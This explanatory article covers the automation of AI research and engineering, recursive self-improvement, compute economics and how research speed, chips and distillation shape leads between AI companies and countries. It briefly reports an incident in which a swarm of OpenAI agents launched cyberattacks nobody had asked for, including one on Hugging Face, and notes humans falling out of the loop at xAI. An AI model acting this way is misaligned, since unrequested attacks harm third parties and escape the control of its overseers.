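# Automating AI research and engineering: its weight in AI competition and its uncertain results

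## What AI research and engineering involves, and what automating it means

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training, testing and improving AI systems. Until about 2023, people did almost all of it. Frontier companies, which train models at or near the best capability available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now use their existing models for a growing share of the work. A better model can then help make the next one better still. Some observers think this loop will soon matter more to competition between companies, and between countries, than market share does. Others expect customers, chips and imitation to matter more, or doubt that automated research will yield much. They disagree partly about what the work consists of, and partly because people use "automation" and "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things.

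### From an idea to a released model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers (its weights) that training sets automatically. Work on a new one starts with ideas for changing the network's design, the mix of training data or the way training rewards good answers. There are always more ideas than anyone can test, and people still do most of the choosing. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's staff set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The *Technical primer* (November 2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the industry in much the same way, but adds that in some projects AI systems propose and test ideas of their own.

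Testing an idea requires turning it into code. AI agents, models that can edit files, run programs and work for hours on a task without further prompting, now write most of this code at the leading companies. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, with engineers directing and reviewing.

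Researchers then try the change on small models, where a failure wastes little computing power. Together, though, these trials use a lot of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 R&D computing power for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape the weights of a public product.

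Agents carry out many of these experiments. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in figures OpenAI released two months later, agents working without human help finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. So a system that can do some tasks lasting several days still fails at more than half of those lasting a few hours, perhaps because the intern's tasks are clearly specified and many others are not.

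Once enough changes have proved useful, the company settles on a recipe and starts the long pretraining run. The network predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and training adjusts its weights to reduce its error, or loss. A run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and much of the work is keeping it going. Agents are good at this. According to Udinmwen, they passed 79% of OpenAI's training-run checks. In one incident Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two or three days.

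A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The tasks sit in "environments", such as a simulated software project with a bug and a test that shows whether the bug has been fixed. People used to build environments slowly by hand. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop held in July 2025, mentions a frontier company employee who was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand of them, far more than one person could have written by hand. Developers also use language models as judges, to filter training data and grade solutions, on a scale no human staff could match.

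Such judges also do much of the next step, evaluation, which tests the finished model for ability, faults and dangers. People still design many of the tests, but one model often grades another. Anthropic, for example, uses one instance of Claude to decide whether another instance's coding session succeeded. This saves a great deal of labour, but a judge with the same blind spots as the model it grades may let mistakes through.

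In the last stage, deployment, engineers write the software that runs the trained model for its users. Running a trained model is called inference, and agents do much worse at this kind of engineering, failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks by Udinmwen's figures. People still decide whether to release the model. However, Toner and colleagues note that companies often use a new model in their own research before the public can use it, so work on the next model may begin with a tool that outsiders have not seen.

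### Compute, compute multipliers and effective compute

All these steps use computing power, or compute. Companies need it to train models, run them, and test research ideas. Compute used to test ideas is called experiment compute. Other things being equal, a model trained with more compute is more capable. But better software can have the same effect as more chips, and much of AI R&D is a search for such software.

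A compute multiplier is a software improvement that lets a given amount of compute produce a result that once needed several times as much. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his February 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball reports Amodei's estimate that human-driven research gives individual companies a multiplier of about four each year. Few single discoveries produce a gain that large. Most of it comes from small improvements to network design, data and tools, which multiply together, so ten separate improvements of 15% make a factor of about four.

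Effective compute combines the two sources of progress:

effective compute = training compute × accumulated compute multipliers

If a company trains this year's model with 3 times as much compute as last year's, and its software has become 4 times as efficient over the same year, effective compute has risen 3 × 4 = 12 times. The new model should be about as capable as one built with last year's methods and 12 times last year's compute. A second year like it would bring the total increase to 144 times. The model does not get better in the same proportion. Hyperdimensional suggests, as a rough rule, that a tenfold increase in compute might take a system from 90% reliability to 99%, and the next tenfold increase only to 99.9%.

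It is uncertain how fast software efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so if the compute needed falls to a quarter, efficiency has risen fourfold. By one simple measure, the time it takes to train a network to the pretraining loss of GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019), efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Estimates for all of model development, including post-training, range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Over two years, the lowest estimate implies a 12-fold increase and the highest a 100-fold increase.

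The rate of pretraining progress may also depend on model size. One study that Cunningham and colleagues review estimates it at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. If that is right, a multiplier measured in a small experiment may not hold at the size of the final run, and the multiplication above is only an approximation.

### Why research and engineering are hard to separate

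AI R&D does not split neatly into engineering for machines and research for people. Toner and colleagues sort its tasks roughly by the two main job titles at frontier companies, but note that the roles overlap. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get compute. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiencies and assemble data.

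In practice, research and engineering overlap a lot. A disappointing experiment may mean that the idea was bad or that the code had a bug, and only someone who understands the code can tell which. An engineer who makes training run 15% faster has found a compute multiplier, just as a scientist with a new network design has. Company executives have said for years that the distinction is false, according to Hyperdimensional, and OpenAI gives its researchers and engineers the same title, "Member of the Technical Staff".

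Ball's essay describes a hypothetical company with 1,000 research and engineering staff, of whom 800 look for gains within the current approach to AI and 200 investigate new approaches. Both groups design experiments, run them, analyse the results and write them up, and both spend a large part of the day writing software. Agents that write software well therefore help both groups.

How much automated researchers would help is uncertain. If efficiency gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, having ten times as many, most of them automated, would raise Amodei's 400% a year to 4,000%. Ball thinks this is unlikely. The human staff may already have been finding most of what was practical to find, in which case automation might double the yearly gain to 800%, or raise it by a fifth to 480%. At worst, there is nothing extra to discover, and the company reaches the same gains sooner.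 For the 200, much depends on how good their ideas are and on whether a new approach needs fresh data from the physical world, as training robots might, because an AI researcher inside a data centre cannot collect it. For both groups, how much remains to be discovered could matter as much as fast coding.

### From Good's essay to company practice

The idea that machines might improve machines dates back to at least the 1960s, when I. J. Good, a mathematician and contemporary of Alan Turing, set it out in an essay. Toner and colleagues date the essay to 1964, Cunningham and colleagues to 1965, and Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) to 1966. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, "an ultraintelligent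 machine could design even better machines", and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The first inference follows from the definition, but the conclusion needs further assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if some other input, such as compute, runs short. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads Good as describing a feedback process in technological development, which could run through a whole organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres. The argument does not require a single program that rewrites its own code, though popular accounts sometimes say it does.

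The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in the 2000s, and may have coined it. It was long used to speculate about the future, until AI companies began applying it to their own work. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that one of its models had made its own training more efficient, and in early 2026 OpenAI said its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had helped build itself. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* recounts both announcements and quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who said of RSI "in the broadest sense" that it "is a present phenomenon".

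### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

Hubinger's qualification matters because people currently use the phrase in at least three ways. The resulting confusion led researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to stop using the phrase as a technical term.

| Meaning | What has to be true | Who uses it this way |
|---|---|---|
| Any feedback | AI contributes something to the making of better AI | Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, according to METR |
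| Full autonomy | AI designs and develops its successor without people | Anthropic; AISI |
| Accelerating feedback | The loop is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential | Nathan Lambert, according to METR |

Whether RSI has begun depends on which of these standards is used. By the loosest, it is already here, and arguably has been for years. Full autonomy has not been reached, and Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet". For the accelerating kind, Cunningham and colleagues prefer the term self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff or chips. In their model, this happens only if a 1% rise in software efficiency raises the flow of further improvements by more than 1%. By their rough calculation, today's AI is below that threshold.

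Autonomy and acceleration can also occur without each other. A company might automate every research task and still make slower progress, if good ideas became scarce faster than the AI improved at finding them. Progress might also keep accelerating while people still made a few of the decisions.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a different kind of test. A system shows "recursive gain" if the successor it helps build is better at the next round of improvement, either because an advance of similar size takes less work or because the same resources produce a larger one. On this view, RSI requires such gains to continue through a sequence of systems, each helping to build the next. A single model that reduces the cost of its own training does not meet this standard. Even a rapid series of better models might not, because adding human or AI workers in parallel can speed up progress even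 when each step takes more effort than the last.

### Partial and full automation

The word "automation" is used almost as loosely. Toner and colleagues apply it to any use of AI that speeds up AI R&D, and reserve "full automation" for AI systems driving the entire process. Between the two they describe a range of tasks, rising from software and hardware engineering, through conducting experiments and proposing them, to strategy and leadership. The agents of 2026 do much of the work at the lower end of this range. Progress at the upper end is harder to see, and when the workshop's findings came out in January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for proposing experiments or for research strategy.

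Automating nearly all of AI research and engineering is very different from automating all of it. If people still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the whole process is only ten times faster, because everything else waits for them. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it on a small scale, when Claude began producing more code and human review became a bottleneck. If AI did all the work, this limit would disappear, and Anthropic thinks the pace would then depend on the supply of compute and how quickly AI found ways to use it better.

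Being able to automate a task is also different from automating it. Cunningham and colleagues call R&D "automatable" once AI can, unaided, make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might still keep its researchers because regulation required it, because new ways of working spread slowly, or because it wanted to stay in control. OpenAI's stated target for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that works "under human supervision". Such a system would still fall short of RSI as AISI defines it.

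## The case that automated research matters more than market share

Even partly automated research could change how AI companies compete. Some people in the industry think a company's research speed will soon matter more than its market share. They argue that market share changes slowly and that a company can lose it when a rival releases a better model, while research speed determines how good the next model is. And since AI models now do much of the research, the company with the best internal models should improve fastest.

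Different people make different parts of this argument. In February 2026, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that automating AI research was probably the most important thing that would happen in the field over the coming year, and that it could change both competition between companies and geopolitics. He did not compare it with market share. Company leaders make that comparison, mostly implicitly, through what they say about faster research and how they use their best models and chips.

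### From market share to research speed

The point about market share has the least written support. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic currently winning and "beating OpenAI at its own game". OpenAI created the mass market for AI models with ChatGPT, so an early hold on customers seems to give limited protection. But one reversal is weak evidence, and prices or marketing might also explain it. Customers also tend to stay for a while because they have signed contracts and switching takes work, so a company's sales partly reflect models it released some time ago.

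The link from research speed to the next model is clearer. *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for Anthropic, argues that ideas that transform the field arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Progress then depends mostly on how fast a company can run experiments, how many it can run at once and how soon it gets results. Ball adds that companies are short of talent and offer their most valued staff tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Automated researchers would ease that shortage. He expected each frontier company's workforce, counting AI agents, to grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

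Better models should make this workforce more productive as well as larger. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make the training code for a small AI system run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that such figures do not carry over to real training runs. Still, a company with Mythos Preview could do far more on this kind of task than one with only Opus 4.

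A rival can buy a model once it is on sale, so the advantage must come partly from using it earlier or using more of it. Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access gives a company time to work out how to do research with a new model, and that a large inference budget lets it apply those methods widely. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, imagined that the result could be "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", after which progress would speed up further (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

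Ball was less sure of the result. He thought automation might only speed up the familiar kind of progress, and that this could matter less than many in the industry believe. He also expected most of the automation to happen out of public view, so a company's customers might notice little until it released a new model, even if its research had been speeding up for months.

### What happens to a six-month lead

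Suppose two companies improve their models at the same speed, and one is six months ahead. Once a company's models reach a certain level of capability, it improves them twice as fast. The table starts when the leader reaches that level and measures progress in months of work at the original speed.

| Months elapsed | Leader's position | Follower's position | Gap in capability | Gap on the calendar |
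|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 months |
| 3 | 6 | −3 | 9 | 6 months |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 months |
| 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 6 months |

In month 6 the follower reaches the level too. By then the leader is ahead by a year of progress at the old speed, which is twice the original gap in capability. But the follower now also works at double speed, so it needs only six months to get to where the leader is, and the gap in time hasn't changed.

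More generally, if the leader's capability at month *t* is C(*t*), the follower's is C(*t* − 6), and the gap between them is C(*t*) − C(*t* − 6). Any acceleration widens this gap, but it cannot lengthen the lead in time, because the follower still reaches each level of capability six months after the leader.

For the lead to grow in time as well, the follower must be slower at each level of capability than the leader was at that level. It might have fewer chips to run its automated researchers, for example, or have to rediscover methods that the leader keeps secret. Suppose the follower's speed rises by only half when it reaches the critical level. It then needs eight months to cover the leader's 12 months of progress. The lead has grown from six months to eight, and it grows by another month for every three that the leader continues at double speed.

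The leader might pay for its extra chips by selling better models, in which case market share would help determine research speed. The lead could also shrink if the follower copied the leader's methods or trained on its models' outputs.

Customers compare the models available on a given day, so the gap in capability matters most to them. For a leader that wants to stop and work on safety, the time the follower needs to catch up matters more. If the leader stopped in month 6 with a year's lead in capability, the follower would draw level in month 12, so the leader could pause for only six months before losing its lead.

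### Amodei and the American lead over China

Amodei has made a similar argument about countries. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, January 2025), he and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, wrote that by 2027 frontier AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They thought the incoming Trump administration had a chance to establish "a historic advantage", and called for strong controls on exports to China.

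Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the American frontier. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which ChinaTalk quotes, Amodei wrote that the release made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He also said a temporary lead could become durable, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones.

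Export controls, which the two-company example leaves out, may slow Chinese companies by limiting their supply of advanced chips. If those companies progress more slowly than American ones did at the same level of capability, the American lead, measured in time, can grow. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier AI. It says democracies have a substantial lead in compute, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it by making it easier for China to catch up.

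The strength of this argument depends partly on how long the current lead is. Brookings, a Washington research institute, puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind, and says export controls and limited capital restrict Chinese companies' access to compute. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it would last. He also asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination, when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. Faster research could widen the lead in models, but turning better models into weapons or industrial output would still take time, and several months may not be enough.

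### Targets for automated researchers

OpenAI has made the most explicit commitment to automated research. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as calling these goals the "core thrust of our research program". The Information has called an automated researcher a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. *MIT Technology Review* reported that OpenAI had refocused its whole research operation on building one, according to AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*.

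OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. The claim is believable because OpenAI defines an intern as a system that does only well-defined tasks under human direction. But AI Productivity had described the promise as a system that could run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries, which is harder. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

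The scale was also smaller than Ball had expected. He understood that OpenAI planned to have hundreds of thousands of automated interns by about November. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. If its research staff numbered in the single-digit thousands, that is under 31,000 agent-workdays a day. Anthropic operates on a similar scale. *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

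The second target requires more independence. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes an automated researcher that would choose what to investigate and need less help from people to run its experiments. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards this.

### Models, chips and money for research

Companies often use their best models before customers can. Anthropic's research staff were working with Mythos Preview by March 2026, when the company asked 130 of them how much it helped. Outside access remained limited, and Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House asked Anthropic not to expand it. Officials seemed to fear that the wrong people would gain access to the model's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve both the government and more customers.

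A March 2025 piece in ChinaTalk describes how research and deployment to customers compete for scarce compute inside the leading companies. A reader objected that adding automated researchers would not speed up research much, because teams already use all the compute they have and an added researcher would help only if its ideas were better than average.

According to OpenAI's figures, by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, that comes to at least $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. OpenAI calculated these amounts at the prices it charges outside developers, so they approximate the sales it gives up if customers are waiting for the same chips. If the chips would otherwise be idle, it gives up much less.

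In August, OpenAI required researchers to run its new model, Astra, in more secure environments after finding early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, compute used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other experiments to run, so a rule that slows work on one model may do little to slow a company's research as a whole.

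Some of the industry's money and talent is moving toward automated research. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. A start-up called Recursive Superintelligence raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Another, Discovery Loop, has funding and computing power from Google and plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first. Its backers seem to be betting on faster research more than on an existing customer base. After interviewing 25 AI researchers, Field concluded in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) that improving AI's ability to program and do AI research was increasingly a top priority at the leading companies.

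Perrigo (2026), in the October TIME story *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, covered a report on how OpenAI, Anthropic and others were working to build self-improving AI while warning about the dangers.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that companies should slow the improvement of their models' capabilities, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. One reason he gave was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the company Hugging Face. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. METR later estimated, in an assessment of Anthropic that the company partly redacted, that capabilities were advancing about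 twice as fast as before (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

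The idea already had support inside the industry. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI R&D through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Altman responded favourably to Amodei's essay. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Elon Musk did too, and that he had said in March that people at xAI were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as its models improved.

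If a company's leaders believe that research speed decides the race, it makes sense for them both to push ahead with automated research and to ask for a slowdown. Favaro and Clark wrote that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead", and that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Amodei likewise says that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead.

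OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes a similar position for a different reason. Kahn reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, but thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn finds this circular because it means responding to powerful AI by building more powerful AI.

Commercial motives could also explain the call. Karpf points out that when Amodei made it, his company was ahead and preparing to go public. Karpf also doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would benefit the leading company, whatever its chief executive believed about recursive self-improvement.

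A lab's sacrifices are better evidence of what it believes than its essays are. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not.

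In that second essay, published on November 30, Anthropic makes a new promise to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Häggström (2026) calls this wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The wait does look likely to slow research only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Even if the new model would have doubled their speed, they would lose only as much progress as they used to make in 14 days, and they could make that up in seven days once they had the model. If it would have made them 25% faster, they would need less than three days.

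A second measure may set Anthropic back more. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay takes up a large part of a lead of several months, though Anthropic can use some of the time for other experiments. Parekh also notes that Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, far longer than Anthropic's own. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors did not seem to expect the measures to hurt the business much.

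In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, favors pausing AI R&D as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed because China was determined to race, the group would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not build AI first.

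The companies' spending on automated research is harder to interpret because coding agents are both research tools and products. A company that cared only about market share would also want to improve them. Turning away paying customers to give researchers the chips would be stronger evidence. The limits on Mythos are the closest example, but the White House's request and the security worries explain them at least as well.

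## The case that customers, chips and imitation matter more

Critics of the argument for research speed say that a research lead is worth less if rivals can copy the results cheaply, and that a company that can't pay for enough chips won't stay ahead for long. Others say models have to learn much of what customers need by working for them, so a large customer base would help research too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that most of AI's economic value will come from outside research.

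### Building on a rival's model

Amodei's hope that self-improving AI could make the American lead durable assumes that the leader can keep its improvements to itself. Suppose a company uses one model to help build a second, uses the second to help build a third, and then sells access to the third. A rival can buy that access and use the third model to build a fourth. Because the rival hasn't paid for the research behind the second and third models, it has more money for the fourth and may finish it first. Self-improving AI would then favour fast followers, companies that catch up by using or copying what a leader has already developed.

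The rival could use the model as a researcher, to write code and run experiments. It could also train its own model on the model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. But these terms are hard to enforce, because a request to fix training code looks much the same whoever sends it.

A better defence is for the leader not to sell its best model. It can keep that model for its own researchers and release a weaker or more specialised one, or sell too little access to the best model for any outsider to run a large research programme on it. Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview show that a company can do this for a while, whatever its reasons. But customers may go to a rival that sells its best model, and the defence fails if someone steals the weights.

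Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, looks at whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. Ho doubts that they can do so by inventing better methods than the leaders do, because testing ideas also takes compute and the richest companies can hire the best people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

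Copying the leaders' methods is easier. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. But the leaders can copy too, and a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. Ho thinks distillation is the most promising way to catch up, because it helps followers much more than leaders.

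### What distillation can copy

Developers can train a "student" model on answers from a "teacher" model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that this practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Developers can reuse each answer after obtaining it once, which is attractive when chips are scarce.

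Student models are usually weaker than their teachers, especially if they are small. Ho compares several Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. The student with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored 72.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Some students also do well on a few benchmarks and worse on everything else. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute. This helps a lot, but probably doesn't make up for having ten times less compute. A follower would still need to do a lot of its own reinforcement learning, since models learn to reason partly by trial and error.

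A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Both governments have a stake in the question, since the American account supports tighter controls and the Chinese one supports leaving developers alone.

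The effects of blocking distillation may be better evidence. Parekh, summarising reporting by The Information, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation far more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers say the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The Chinese company Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but didn't. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to these safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

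In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the best Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. By those figures, distillation shortens the American lead by three to six months, a large share of it, but Chinese companies would still be less than a year behind without it. The researchers made this informal estimate before the latest American restrictions on chips.

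### The two-company example with copying

In the earlier example, the follower sped up just as the leader had, so the lead stayed at six months. Now suppose the follower can also copy any model the leader has released. Copying takes three months, and the follower starts in month 0. As before, the table measures progress in months of work at the original speed.

| Months elapsed | Leader | Follower without copying | Follower copying each release | Follower copying, if the leader withholds models for three months |
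|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 | 24 | 12 | 18 | 12 |

Copying cuts the lead from six months to three, and the gap in capability settles at 6 instead of 12. But if the leader keeps each model to itself for three months, the copy arrives six months after the original. By then the follower would have matched the original through its own research, so copying might save it money but not time.

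In general:

lead in time = the smaller of (the follower's lag using its own research) and (withholding time + copying time)

Copying matters most when the follower is short of chips. In the earlier version, where the follower's speed rose by only half, the lead grew by one month every three months. With copying, the lead stops growing at six months unless the leader withholds its models for longer. So a company that wants a compounding lead has to withhold its models for longer and longer, and give up more and more sales.

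In practice, copies are usually worse than the originals, so a follower would do less well than this. It also can't overtake the leader by copying alone. It has to spend what it has saved on its own research, and the leader will be doing research with better models.

### How long leads have lasted

Much of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best ones are Chinese. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months.

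Later figures cover narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and a figure published in September gives about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. These lags are longer, but it isn't clear that open models have fallen further behind overall, because they may always have been weaker at these skills.

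The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers of open models may be preparing them for the public tests, or training them on data that happens to resemble those tests. A customer with an unusual task should probably expect a lag closer to the one on private benchmarks.

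Even on one index, "four months behind" can be misleading. Over the same period, the open models' average gap was 8 ECI points. OpenAI took eight months to gain that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

The figures differ partly because the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, above the 150.0 of GPT-5 from the previous August and below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November. It was therefore between five and eight months behind, depending on the comparison. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did a similar analysis with another index and found that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, had matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. By then the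 best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

The record for countries is longer. From 2023 until at least the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was American. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and by between four and 14 months at different times. Chinese companies never took the lead, even though they could copy from American ones. But the American lead didn't grow steadily, which one might have expected if better models were already making research much faster in the United States than in China. AI agents did much less of the research then than they do now, so the next few years may be different.

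All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. A leader that withholds its best model is further ahead in research than they suggest.

### Customers as a source of compute

Customers provide much of the money that pays for chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a "flywheel" in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. By August, Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was above $65 billion, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

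Smaller rivals can't spend on that scale. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese company, combined. If research needs as much compute as some people think, a company that loses its customers will eventually see its research slow down.

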